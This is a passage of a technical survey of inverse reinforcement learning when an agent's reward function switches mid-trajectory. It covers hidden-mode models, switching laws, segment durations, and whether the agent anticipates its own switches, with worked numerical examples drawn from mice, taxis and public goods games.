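# Inferring Switching Reward Functions from Behaviour: Inverse Reinforcement Learning When the Objective Changes Mid-Trajectory

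## What is inferred from behaviour, and when is one reward function not enough?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a taxi driver, a mouse, or a person steering a robot arm. The reward function scores states or actions with numbers and represents what the agent wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function instead, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total reward.

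Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that a single reward function governs the whole recording. This is sometimes a fair simplification, but it is false for a thirsty animal that looks for water, drinks, and then does something else. A smaller literature lets the reward function change partway through a recording, at unmarked times. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) start from the premise that one unchanging reward function cannot capture an agent that switches goals within an episode.

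*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual reason for inferring a reward function instead of copying the behaviour. Copied behaviour tends to fail when the surroundings change even slightly, whereas a reward function still applies, and an algorithm can compute new behaviour from it. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem, the uses he had in mind also included a scientific one, building models of human and animal behaviour, where the reward function is hard to write by hand.

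### The model of a decision maker

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics P(s′ | s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor makes a reward one step later worth only γ times as much. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Adding a reward function r(s, a) gives the agent a problem whose solution is a policy π(a | s), the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, and it is called a demonstration when it serves as data.

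A flawless agent would always take the best action. Real agents slip, and a model that gave every slip zero probability would collapse at the first one. Much of the field therefore assumes a softmax policy (also called a Boltzmann policy), which picks better actions exponentially more often, but not always. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives it from a pair of equations:

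Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and carrying on as usual afterwards. V(s) is the value of being in state s. The two together make up the soft Bellman equation, and the policy follows from them:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The equations are called "soft" because of the second line, where the ordinary Bellman equation for the flawless agent has the largest Q-value. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth approximation to that maximum. It is at least the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The equations define Q in terms of itself, but because γ is less than 1, repeatedly substituting any first guess into them converges to a unique solution.

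Only differences between Q-values affect the agent's choice. If one action's Q-value exceeds another's by ln 4, about 1.386, the agent takes it four times as often. The size of the rewards therefore determines how consistently the agent picks the higher-valued action, and small rewards produce nearly random behaviour.

Two research traditions arrived at this rule separately. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice assume that the agent always picks the best action, but that each action's payoff includes a random shock only the agent sees. Machine-learning researchers assume that the agent gets a bonus for randomising, measured by entropy. Kang proves that, when their scales are matched, the two models give the same equations and the same probability for every trajectory, so no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish them.

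### From behaviour back to reward

With a softmax policy, inverse reinforcement learning becomes a problem of maximum likelihood: find the reward function under which the recorded actions are most probable. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, set this out in its simplest form. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with weights θ. For any θ they compute the Q-values and the policy, and then add up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions:

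L(θ) = Σ ln π(a | s; θ), summed over every recorded state and action

They then adjust θ to raise L, recompute the policy, and repeat. (Their version differs slightly, replacing the logarithm in the second Bellman line with a weighted average of Q-values.) The method takes the dynamics as given. The dynamics influence which states the agent reaches, but their contribution to the probability is the same for every θ, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

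For example, an agent on a five-by-five grid walks from a start cell to a goal without stepping in any puddles. The features mark each cell as goal, puddle or bare ground. From this one path, the algorithm gives the goal the highest reward and puddles a lower reward than ground. It does so because an agent indifferent to puddles would spread its probability over all the equally short routes, including those through puddles, which would make the observed path less likely. The agent could still have missed the puddles by luck, since its path was one of many equally short routes.

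Infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy, a problem that Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls degeneracy. For example, adding a constant to every reward trivially preserves the policy, and potential shaping also preserves it, though less obviously.

### Changes between trajectories and changes within one

Researchers have doubted since the field began that a single reward function is always enough. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and then Ng and Russell two years later, left open whether an observer could find "locally consistent" reward functions when behaviour is strongly inconsistent with the pursuit of any single one. Each function would account for the behaviour in its own region of the state space. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, by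 Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, quotes this question as its starting point.

Whether a single reward function is enough depends partly on how flexible it is. If it can score every state-action pair separately, and the agent follows a softmax policy, then it can reproduce any fixed policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If r(s, a) = ln π(a | s), then V(s) = 0 in every state solves the soft Bellman equation, and the resulting policy is π. One reward function can therefore, in principle, account for behaviour that is unusual in only part of the state space, although a reward function built from a handful of features can reproduce far fewer policies. Under this model, no single reward function can reproduce an agent whose action probabilities in the same state change over time for reasons the recorded state leaves out. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a driver who sets out for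 a food centre by the highway and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect.

The first methods to allow several reward functions assumed that the reward function changes only between trajectories. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to get to the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. The trips are unlabelled, so their algorithm has to group them by reward function. It starts with K random reward functions and alternates two steps. First, it computes the probability that each reward function produced each trajectory. This probability is proportional to how common the reward function is, multiplied by the product of the action probabilities along the trajectory under that reward function. Then it refits each reward function by maximum likelihood, weighting each trajectory by the probability that this reward function produced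 it.

On the puddle grid, the clustering algorithm received twelve trajectories, five from a walker that avoided puddles and seven from one that ignored them, and could form up to five clusters. It returned two distinct policies and three duplicates. In a second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, from careful to deliberately crashing into everything. A learner that grouped the trips by inferred objective served a particular driver much better than a learner that treated all the trips as having the same objective.

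Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), removed the need to choose the number of clusters, K. Their Dirichlet process prior lets each trajectory either join an existing cluster, with a probability that grows with the cluster's size, or open a new one. They simulated three drivers with different reward functions and measured how much value a driver would lose by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Fitting every trajectory alone lost 0.52 on average, and their method lost about 0.35. The earlier algorithm, limited to the correct number of three clusters, lost 4.53. It ended up with 2.2 clusters on average, so it must have merged drivers with different reward functions, which lost far more value than fitting each trajectory alone.

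Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) reverse the order in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network first groups similar trajectories, and then a standard method fits a reward function to each group. They report better clusters and rewards than a leading earlier system, without needing to know the number of groups in advance.

All three methods, however, assume that each trajectory has a single objective. Choi and Kim state explicitly that the reward function does not change within a trajectory. Mone and colleagues build the assumption into their network by training it to bring the representation of each short piece of a trajectory closer to that of the whole. This is sensible if the assumption holds, but if the objective changed halfway, the training would tend to blur the difference an observer wanted to find.

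When the reward function can change within a trajectory, the mode is the hidden variable that indicates which reward function is in force at each step. Some papers call it an intention. A switch is a step at which the mode changes, and a segment is the stretch between two switches. The switching law gives the probability of the next mode. Sorting whole trajectories is the special case in which the switching law allows no switches within a trajectory.

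Changing preferences also matter to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that existing techniques model people's preferences with one static reward function, although preferences change and AI systems may themselves change them. In their example, Alice tells an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order some. Inference could at best establish when Alice's objective changed, not whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later preference. They compare eight answers to that second question, and each either risks rewarding the system for undesirable influence on people or makes it too cautious to be of much use. Detecting a change is also hard, because a person who reverses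 a choice may have changed their mind or just lost attention. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people repeatedly which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and on average people reversed their answer to the same case some 6 to 20% of the time.

### A walker on a ring

A toy example shows exactly how a single reward function fails. An agent lives on a ring of cells and moves one cell clockwise or anticlockwise at each step. It has two modes, C and A. In mode C, a clockwise step earns ln 4 and an anticlockwise step earns nothing. In mode A, these rewards are swapped. At each step the mode stays the same with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1, regardless of the agent's position or move, so a segment lasts ten steps on average. An observer records the cells and moves but not the mode.

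The policy in mode C follows from the soft Bellman equation. All cells are equivalent, so V is the same everywhere and the future term, γV, is the same for both actions. The Q-values differ only by the immediate reward, ln 4, so the agent is four times as likely to go clockwise as anticlockwise, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In mode A it goes anticlockwise with probability 0.8.

Suppose we fit one reward function to a long recording in which the agent spends half its time in each mode, and half of the recorded moves in every cell are clockwise. The most likely single policy chooses each direction with probability 0.5. The corresponding reward function gives clockwise and anticlockwise steps the same reward, even though the agent clearly prefers one direction in each mode. The average log-likelihood is ln 0.5, or −0.693 per step. An observer who knew the mode at every step could use the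 right policy each time and would average 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.500 per step.

Regional reward functions, as in Russell and Ng's question, do not help, because every cell shows the same even split. Sorting whole trajectories by mode does not help either. If a long trajectory is assigned entirely to mode C, half its moves have probability 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The average log-likelihood is then −0.916 per step, which is worse than the coin toss at −0.693. An algorithm that maximises likelihood could raise this average by flattening both reward functions, but only back to −0.693.

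The recording still differs from a series of coin tosses. The agent repeats its previous direction 64.4% of the time, rather than half the time, because two neighbouring steps usually belong to the same segment. All the evidence about the modes is in the order of the moves, which the single-reward fit ignores. The best score an observer can reach by using the order, without seeing the modes, is between −0.693 and −0.500.

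## What hidden-variable model does a switching objective require?

To account for the walker on the ring, a model needs a variable that the recording leaves out. Choi, Yeung and Zhang introduced a suitable model, the hidden-mode Markov decision process, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, to control systems whose surroundings change. It consists of a small set of Markov decision processes, one for each mode, that share their states and actions, and a Markov chain that governs the changes of mode. Their example is a set of lifts in an office building that has a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet hours. The controller observes the state, such as where the lifts are and which buttons people have pressed, but it can't observe or affect the mode.

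The hidden-mode model is a special case of the partially observable Markov decision process, the general model of an agent that sees only part of its situation. It has far fewer parameters because it describes changes of mode separately from changes of state. For a traffic-light problem with eight states, three modes and two actions, the formulas from Choi and colleagues give 393 parameters for the hidden-mode model and 1,152 for the general one.

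Inverse reinforcement learning differs from the lift problem in two ways. First, only the reward function changes between modes, whereas each mode in the lift problem can have its own dynamics. Second, the agent acts on the current reward function, and only the observer has to infer which one it is. The lift controller can't see the mode, and neither can the agent in more recent work such as *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

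*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out this version for animal behaviour in a method called SWIRL. Each of its K modes z has a reward function r(s, a; z). Solving the soft Bellman equation for that reward function, as though the mode would last forever, gives the mode's softmax policy π(a | s, z).

### The probability of a trajectory

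Let sₜ, aₜ and zₜ be the state, action and mode at step t of a trajectory with T steps. Their joint probability is a product:

P(s, a, z) = p(s₁) p(z₁) π(a₁ | s₁, z₁) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁) π(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ), with t running from 2 to T

The factors p(s₁) and p(z₁) are the probabilities of the starting state and the starting mode. Each later step adds factors for the dynamics, the switching law and the policy, in that order.

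The model can be drawn as a graph with a row of modes, a row of states and a row of actions, with time running from left to right. An arrow leads from each mode to the next. Each action has arrows from the mode and state at the same step, and each state has arrows from the previous state and action. If the switching law depends on the state, an arrow also leads from each state to the next mode. No arrow leads directly from a mode to a state, so the mode affects the states only through the agent's actions. The dynamics factors are therefore the same for every sequence of modes and cannot help the observer tell the modes apart.

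Since nobody recorded the modes, the probability of the data is the sum of this product over every possible sequence of modes. Suppose the walker on the ring starts in either mode with probability 0.5 and makes two clockwise moves. For each of the four possible mode sequences, the factors below are the probabilities of the starting mode, the first move, keeping or changing the mode, and the second move:

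- C then C: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288
- C then A: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008
- A then C: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008
- A then A: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018

They add up to 0.322, compared with 0.25 for a pair of coin tosses. Summing keeps the uncertainty about which sequence occurred. An observer who kept only the most likely sequence would treat "C then C" as certain, although its probability given the two moves is 0.288 / 0.322, or about 89%.

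A trajectory of 500 steps with three modes has 3⁵⁰⁰ possible mode sequences, roughly 10²³⁸, but there is no need to list them. Define αₜ(z) as the probability of everything recorded up to step t together with mode z at step t. Then

αₜ(z) = P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) π(aₜ | sₜ, z) Σ_z′ αₜ₋₁(z′) P(z | z′, sₜ₋₁)

and adding up the last α over the modes gives the probability of the whole trajectory. Each step needs about K² multiplications, so the total here is a few thousand. Ke and colleagues call the summation intractable, but they compute their own test scores with this recursion. The harder problem is finding the reward functions and the switching law that make the sum as large as possible.

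### How it differs from an ordinary hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model also has an unseen chain and produces an observation at every step, but in its basic form each observation depends only on the hidden state. Here the action depends on both the mode and the observed state, so the same action can be evidence for different modes in different places. For example, a left turn may lead a mouse towards water at one junction and towards home at another.

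A more similar model is the autoregressive hidden Markov model, which neuroscientists use to divide recordings of animal movement into segments. In this model, the next state depends on the current state and the hidden mode, with no actions represented. Ke and colleagues point out that the two models coincide when each action leads with certainty to a different next state, because the next state then reveals the action. The remaining difference is that the autoregressive model estimates action probabilities directly, whereas inverse reinforcement learning derives them from a reward function.

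That derivation doesn't always restrict the model. If the reward function scores every state-action pair separately, the two models can give the same probability to every trajectory. The reward function constrains the fit only if it has fewer free parameters than the policy, for example when it depends only on the state or on a handful of features. Then an animal's choices at one junction also help predict its choices at another.

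### Switching laws

The models differ mainly in their switching law. The table gives the number of free parameters in four versions of this law, excluding the starting probabilities, where |S| is the number of states. The last column gives the total for three modes and 127 states, the number in a mouse labyrinth used to compare several of these methods.

| What determines the next mode | Free parameters | Three modes, 127 states |
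|---|---|---|
| Present mode | K(K − 1) | 6 |
| Present mode and state, in a table | \|S\| K(K − 1) | 762 |
| Present mode and d observed features | d K(K − 1) | 12 if d = 2 |
| Observations so far, through a recurrent network | Size of the network | About 50,000 |

**A plain Markov chain.** The simplest law is a fixed matrix Λ of probabilities:

P(zₜ = j | zₜ₋₁ = i) = Λᵢⱼ

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) uses this law. The law cannot represent a switch with a cause, because the probability of leaving a mode is the same wherever the agent is and whatever has just happened. The paper's own test environment, in which an agent crosses a five-by-five grid towards a goal, has two switching rules that no fixed matrix can reproduce. Each time the agent runs into a barrier, it changes objective with probability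 0.3. If the episode is still going at the eighth step, the agent gives up and heads home with probability 0.5.

Even so, the fitted model's probability that the agent had given up, averaged over 1,024 trajectories, matched the true curve. This is possible because the switching law is only part of the evidence about the mode, and when two policies differ strongly, a few actions are enough to correct a poor prior guess. Averaging over trajectories also makes the test more lenient, since errors in individual trajectories can cancel.

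*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applies the same model to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games. In each round, each player chooses how much money to put into a shared pot, which benefits the group but costs the contributor. The modes are cooperative and defective, and the study classes 21.4% of players as "Switchers" who often reverse. Under a plain chain, a cooperative player is equally likely to turn defective whether the others have just contributed everything or nothing. The model can therefore represent retaliation as part of the policy within a mode, but not as the reason for a switch.

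**A chain that depends on the state.** Nguyen and colleagues let the switching probabilities vary with the state. One option is a separate matrix for every state, which can express "switch at the toll gate" directly. It needs many parameters, though, and it gives no estimate for a state that no demonstration visits. Their alternative is a generalized linear model, in which a vector φ of observed features determines the probabilities:

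P(zₜ = j | zₜ₋₁ = i, φ) = exp(ωᵢⱼ · φ) / (1 + Σₗ exp(ωᵢₗ · φ))

The weights ωᵢⱼ are the parameters. The sum runs over all modes except one reference mode, whose probability is 1 divided by the same denominator.

In one simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, the first entry of φ is 1 at a barrier and 0 elsewhere, and the second is always 1. For an agent heading to its destination, the weights for keeping that objective are −11 and 12. At a barrier they add up to 1, so the agent turns back with probability 1 / (1 + e), or 0.269. Elsewhere only the second weight applies, and the probability is about six in a million. Nguyen and colleagues then removed every demonstration that passed through one of the barrier cells. The fitted law still came close to the true probabilities at that cell, because the demonstrations at other barriers had been used to fit it.

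They used the same law for 59 taxi trips over a network of 193 road segments in Singapore. With two modes, a table would have needed 386 free probabilities, far too many to estimate from 59 trips. The linear model needed four weights, two for the taxi's speed and two constants. A driver in the mode that favours a detour tended to stay in it at low speed and leave it at high speed, while a driver heading straight for the destination hardly ever switched. A table of road segments also cannot capture speed, which varies from one visit to the next.

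Ke and colleagues treat Nguyen's earlier model as a special case of theirs, but the two differ slightly in when the mode changes. In Nguyen's model, the new mode depends on the state the agent has just reached, so a driver who arrives at a toll gate can act on the new objective there, one step sooner than in Ke's, where the new mode depends on the state the agent has just left.

*DDCO* (2017), a robot-learning paper, uses another form of state-dependent law. It divides demonstrations into sub-policies without inferring rewards. When the agent reaches state s, the current sub-policy h ends with probability ψ(s; h), and a new one then starts with probability η(h′ | s). A table of these probabilities needs 2K − 1 numbers per state instead of K(K − 1), which is 9 instead of 20 for five modes. But the choice of the next mode doesn't depend on which mode has just ended, so this law couldn't describe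 an animal that at the same junction always goes home after drinking and always explores after resting.

**Rewards that depend on recent history.** All the laws so far fail when the agent's past matters and the present state doesn't record it. Ke and colleagues address part of this problem by changing the reward function. They combine state-dependent switching, P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁), with rewards and policies that depend on the last L states:

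r(sₜ₋L₊₁, …, sₜ, aₜ; zₜ) and π(aₜ | sₜ₋L₊₁, …, sₜ, zₜ)

The motivating case is a water port that gives a drink only once per visit. A reward for being at the port would make it worthwhile to stay there indefinitely. With L = 2, the reward function can give a higher reward for arriving from somewhere else, or for leaving after a drink, than for staying put.

To solve the soft Bellman equation, Ke and colleagues treat each sequence of L states as a single larger state, so the number of states grows as |S|ᴸ. Sheng and colleagues note that for the 127-node labyrinth, L = 2 gives 127², or 16,129 states. L = 3 would give more than two million. These counts are worst cases, because the labyrinth is a branching tree whose 126 connections allow a mouse only 252 different moves from one node to another. Ke and colleagues ran their method with L = 4, which took two to three hours on a graphics processor,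 compared with at most half an hour for L = 2.

They tested the components on simulated trajectories of an agent that alternates between a home and a water port on a small grid. Only the version with both state-dependent switching and L = 2 recovered the rewards accurately. Versions with a plain chain were less accurate and less consistent at labelling the mode at each step. The simulated agent's rewards and switches followed the full model, so the test shows that leaving out a real dependence makes inference less accurate, but not how often real behaviour has that dependence.

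Memory in the reward function is also partly interchangeable with memory in the switching law. A mouse that drinks and then walks away may have switched to a new objective at the port, or it may have kept a single objective that rewards leaving after a drink. The window of L states is still short, and neither the reward function nor the switching law in this model can represent fatigue that builds up over hundreds of steps unless the state records it.

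**A recurrent network.** Sheng and colleagues replace the chain with a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary of the trajectory at each step. From that summary it computes a weight fₜ(k) for each mode k, and the weights add up to 1. Their method, PRISM, then obtains the mode probability by multiplying the weight by the policy:

P(zₜ = k | data) = fₜ(k) π(aₜ | sₜ, k) / Σⱼ fₜ(j) π(aₜ | sₜ, j)

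Their test case is an agent with a hidden frustration counter c, which rises by one at every barrier. The probability of changing objective is 0.15c, capped at 0.9, and the counter returns to zero after a switch. The grid cell alone doesn't determine this probability, since it differs between an agent's first visit to a barrier and its fifth. The network can in principle count the barriers.

PRISM's measured advantage over Zhu's plain chain was small. The two were close in held-out log-likelihood. When the agent had given up, the error in the state values implied by the recovered rewards was 5.60 for PRISM and 6.12 for the chain, with reported spreads of about 0.4 on each. When the agent was pursuing the goal, the errors were 2.40 and 2.51, and a single reward function did better than either, at 2.06.

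A drawback of PRISM is that it has no arrow from one mode to the next, and the modes at different steps are independent given the observations. A mode can persist only because the network's input keeps favouring it or because the training procedure discourages change. If the evidence is evenly balanced between two modes for two steps in a row, the model assigns a probability of one half to a switch between them, even for an agent that rarely switches.

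In the labyrinth experiment, Sheng and colleagues added two penalties on step-to-step changes in the weights. They describe these as regularizers, not as a prior over mode sequences, and set both to zero in their other experiments. A variant that restored a dependence on the previous mode predicted behaviour about as well, but its reward maps were harder to interpret.

The network's input creates a further difficulty. In the grid and labyrinth experiments, the input at step t is the pair (sₜ, aₜ), which includes the action the model has to explain. On the ring, such a network could put all its weight on mode C after seeing a clockwise move and on mode A after seeing an anticlockwise one. Every recorded move would then score 0.8, and the average log score would be ln 0.8, or −0.223 per step. That is better than the −0.500 of an observer who knows the true modes, but it isn't a real log-likelihood,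 because the "probabilities" of the two possible moves would add up to 1.6. Any held-out score computed with such weights therefore can't be compared with a Markov chain's score.

The remedy is to give the network only the present state and the earlier actions. After one clockwise move on the ring, it could learn to give mode C a weight of 0.74, which makes a second clockwise move 64.4% likely, as under the true chain. Such a network can match the chain's predictions of behaviour while still treating the modes as independent.

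### How long a segment lasts

A plain Markov chain also fixes the distribution of segment lengths. If a mode continues with probability p at each step, a segment lasts exactly n steps when the mode continues n − 1 times and then ends:

P(length = n) = pⁿ⁻¹ (1 − p)

Segment lengths follow a geometric distribution with mean 1 / (1 − p). Even on the ring, where the mean is ten steps, the most likely length is one step. The chance of switching also doesn't depend on how long the segment has lasted, so a segment that has already lasted thirty steps will last another ten on average.

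The mean also determines the spread, because the standard deviation divided by the mean equals √p, which is close to 1 when segments are long. *BEAGLE* (2026), a system that simulates students, checked this ratio against records of real students. Among low performers, segments in a state labelled "enacting" had a ratio of 1.35, 42% above the geometric prediction, because students either moved on quickly or got badly stuck. A mode with a typical duration, such as a rest that nearly always takes about a minute, would have a ratio below the prediction.

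A semi-Markov law removes the constraint by separating how long a mode lasts from what follows it. In *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026), a process that enters mode i stays there for n steps with probability dᵢ(n), then moves to a different mode j with probability ωᵢⱼ. For K modes, the transition probabilities ωᵢⱼ take K(K − 2) free parameters, and the number of duration parameters depends on the choice of dᵢ. Geometric durations add one parameter per mode and make the model equivalent to the plain Markov chain. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) gives the conversion in both directions. A negative binomial distribution takes two parameters per mode and can fit the mean and spread of the durations separately, so a three-mode model has nine parameters instead of the six needed with geometric durations.

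Estimating a separate probability for every length is more flexible but usually requires a maximum length. *Flexible estimation of the state dwell-time distribution in hidden semi-Markov models* (2021) avoids the maximum by estimating separate probabilities only for short lengths and using a geometric distribution for long ones. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* already fits a semi-Markov law to the behaviour of more than 100 mice learning a visual task, but its hidden states represent components of behaviour, not reward functions. The switching laws of Zhu, Nguyen and Ke all determine at every step whether the mode changes.

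This matters less with a state-dependent law, because segment lengths are generally not geometric. If an animal stops searching for water only when it reaches the port, the segment lasts as long as the journey. Such a law still can't represent an internal clock, such as thirst that returns after a certain time wherever the animal is.

Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, added semi-Markov durations to the hidden-mode model. They argued that a lift system that makes decisions every second shouldn't have a chance of leaving the rush hour at every decision. They also proved that an ordinary Markov chain can imitate a semi-Markov law if each mode has one copy for each possible number of remaining steps. Three modes lasting up to 50 steps would become 150 modes, and unbounded durations would require infinitely many. The same method works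 for the frustration counter. Its switching probability stops rising at six barriers, so two objectives and seven possible counts, from zero to six, make 14 modes, which share two reward functions and follow an ordinary state-dependent chain.

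## Does the agent know that its objective will change?

An agent may or may not know its own switching law. A thirsty mouse may head for water without considering what it will want next, or it may choose a route that also suits its next objective. Two mice with the same reward functions and switching law can therefore behave differently, so an observer has to make an assumption about whether the agent knows the law before inferring any rewards.

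An unaware agent plans as if its current reward function will last forever, no matter how often it has changed before, while an aware agent takes future switches into account. Nguyen et al., Zhu et al., Ke et al. and Sheng et al. all assume an unaware agent.

### Two Bellman equations

For an unaware agent, each mode z has its own soft Bellman equation:

Q_z(s, a) = r(s, a; z) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V_z(s′)

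V_z(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q_z(s, a)

Neither the switching law nor the reward functions of the other modes appear in this equation. Zhu and Sheng use a slightly different version, which replaces V_z(s′) with the largest Q-value at s′. Their agent sometimes chooses a suboptimal action but plans as if it never will again, so its plans ignore both its own future mistakes and future changes in its objective.

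An aware agent averages the value of the next step over the next mode:

Q(s, a, z) = r(s, a; z) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_z′ P(z′ | z, s) V(s′, z′)

V(s, z) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a, z)

This is the ordinary soft Bellman equation with the pair (s, z) as the state. (With Nguyen's timing, the next mode depends on the state just reached, so P(z′ | z, s′) replaces P(z′ | z, s).) The policy in each mode now depends on every mode's reward function and on the switching law.

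The two assumptions sometimes lead to the same behaviour. On the ring, where all cells are equivalent and moves don't affect when the mode flips, an aware walker in mode C still goes clockwise with probability 0.8. Awareness matters when the current action affects how well placed the agent will be after a switch. If switching depends on the state, the action can also affect whether a switch happens, and an aware agent may avoid states where a switch is likely.

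### A choice that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent in mode 1 must enter one of two cells, X or Y, and can never leave the cell it chooses. X gives a reward of 1 per step in mode 1 and 0 in mode 2. Y gives 0.8 per step in mode 1 and 1 in mode 2. Rewards start on the step when the agent chooses, and the discount factor is 0.9. After each step in mode 1, the mode switches permanently to mode 2 with probability 0.2.

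An unaware agent expects mode 1 to last. It values X at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and Y at 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8, so a softmax policy picks X 88% of the time.

For an aware agent, let x and y be the values of the two cells in mode 1. In mode 2, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 10, so

x = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8x + 0.2 × 0), which gives x = 1 / 0.28 = 3.57

y = 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.8y + 0.2 × 10), which gives y = 2.6 / 0.28 = 9.29

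The aware agent picks Y 99.7% of the time. Suppose an observer sees many of these choices and knows that the agent was in mode 1, but wrongly assumes that it was unaware. The choices imply that Y is worth 5.71 more than X. If mode 1 lasted forever, a difference of that size would require Y to give 0.57 more reward per step, so the observer infers that Y gives more reward in mode 1. In fact, Y gives 0.2 less reward per step in mode 1, and more data would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

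Expecting even rare switches changes the agent's choice from X to Y. If the agent believes that the switching probability is q, it values X at 1 / (0.1 + 0.9q) and Y at (0.8 + 9q) / (0.1 + 0.9q). Y is the better choice once q exceeds 0.022, which is a ninth of the true switching probability of 0.2. At the true probability, an aware agent prefers Y only if its discount factor is above 0.5.

The aware equation also assumes that the agent scores future steps by the reward function that will be in force then. This is natural for a mouse that expects to be thirsty, but it doesn't fit Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. She foresaw that her preferences would change and judged the future by her present ones. An agent like Alice would value X at 10 and Y at 8 and would usually choose X, just as an unaware agent would. But if it could leave the cells, it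 might also give up some reward to lock itself into X, unlike an unaware agent.

### How the wrong assumption distorts the rewards

The error in the example follows a general formula. If the reward function can score every state-action pair separately, an unaware model can reproduce an aware agent's policy exactly, using these altered rewards:

r̃(s, a; z) = r(s, a; z) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_z′ P(z′ | z, s) [V(s′, z′) − V(s′, z)]

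Here V is the aware agent's value function. Putting r̃ into the unaware equation gives the aware agent's Q-values. The added term is the discounted gain or loss that the agent expects from a switch on the next step. For X in mode 1, r̃ = 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (0 − 3.57) = 0.36. For Y, r̃ = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (10 − 9.29) = 0.93.

Since the altered rewards reproduce the policy, the mistake doesn't affect held-out log-likelihood here and shows only when circumstances change. Without the locks, for example, the agent can choose a cell afresh at every step, so its current choice no longer commits it to anything. In mode 1 it now picks X 55% of the time, but an observer using the altered rewards would predict 36%. This failure is serious because transfer to new surroundings is a main reason for inferring rewards. If the reward function has only a few features, it may be unable to express the added term.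 The unaware model would then fit worse than an aware one, and comparing the two would give some evidence about whether the agent expects the change.

The distortion could affect published reward maps. In the labyrinth, the "explore" mode that Ke and colleagues inferred gives a reward of 0.7, on a 0-to-1 scale, for reaching the water port from elsewhere. Exploring mice may find the port attractive, but an exploring mouse that expects to be thirsty again soon would also gain from being near water. An observer who assumed that the mouse didn't anticipate the change would record that gain as a reward for the port.

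Tests on simulated data in the papers by Zhu, Ke and Sheng don't show whether real agents know that their objective will change, because the simulated agents were designed not to know. Each followed one fixed policy per objective, which took no account of later switches. Ke and colleagues report one piece of indirect evidence from mice wandering in an empty arena. Their method gave very similar results with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.95, which correspond to planning about 3 and 20 steps ahead. Knowing about future switches affects an agent's behaviour only through the future rewards it expects, so this knowledge may make little difference in that dataset. However, both fits assumed that the mice were unaware of future switches.

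### The exchange over adding the mode to the state

In 2015, an anonymous reviewer of Nguyen's paper asked why it did not add the index of the current reward function to the state. Nobody records the index, so adding it would make the problem partially observable, and inverse reinforcement learning methods for such problems already existed.

Nguyen and colleagues replied that those methods need an observation model, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. They argued that this model would be hard to specify or to learn from the recorded states, actions and features. They give a second reason in the paper. The features that trigger a switch, such as a taxi's speed on a particular road, are usually unknown until the agent gets there, so it can't use them in planning. Instead, the agent computes one policy per reward function in advance and switches between these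 policies on the way. Another reviewer had asked why speed wasn't part of the reward function. Nguyen and colleagues answered that a driver learns the speed on a road only by driving along it, and the reviewer acknowledged that the response had cleared up a misconception.

The first reason rules out the methods the reviewer had in mind, but it doesn't rule out adding the mode to the state. Those methods are for an agent that is uncertain about its state, whereas here only the observer is uncertain about the mode. Adding the mode to the state therefore gives the agent the fully observed problem in the aware Bellman equation, which needs no observation model.

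The second reason is better but covers fewer cases. A driver who doesn't know today's speed on a road may still know how often traffic there is slow. The driver can then average the switching law over the possible features φ:

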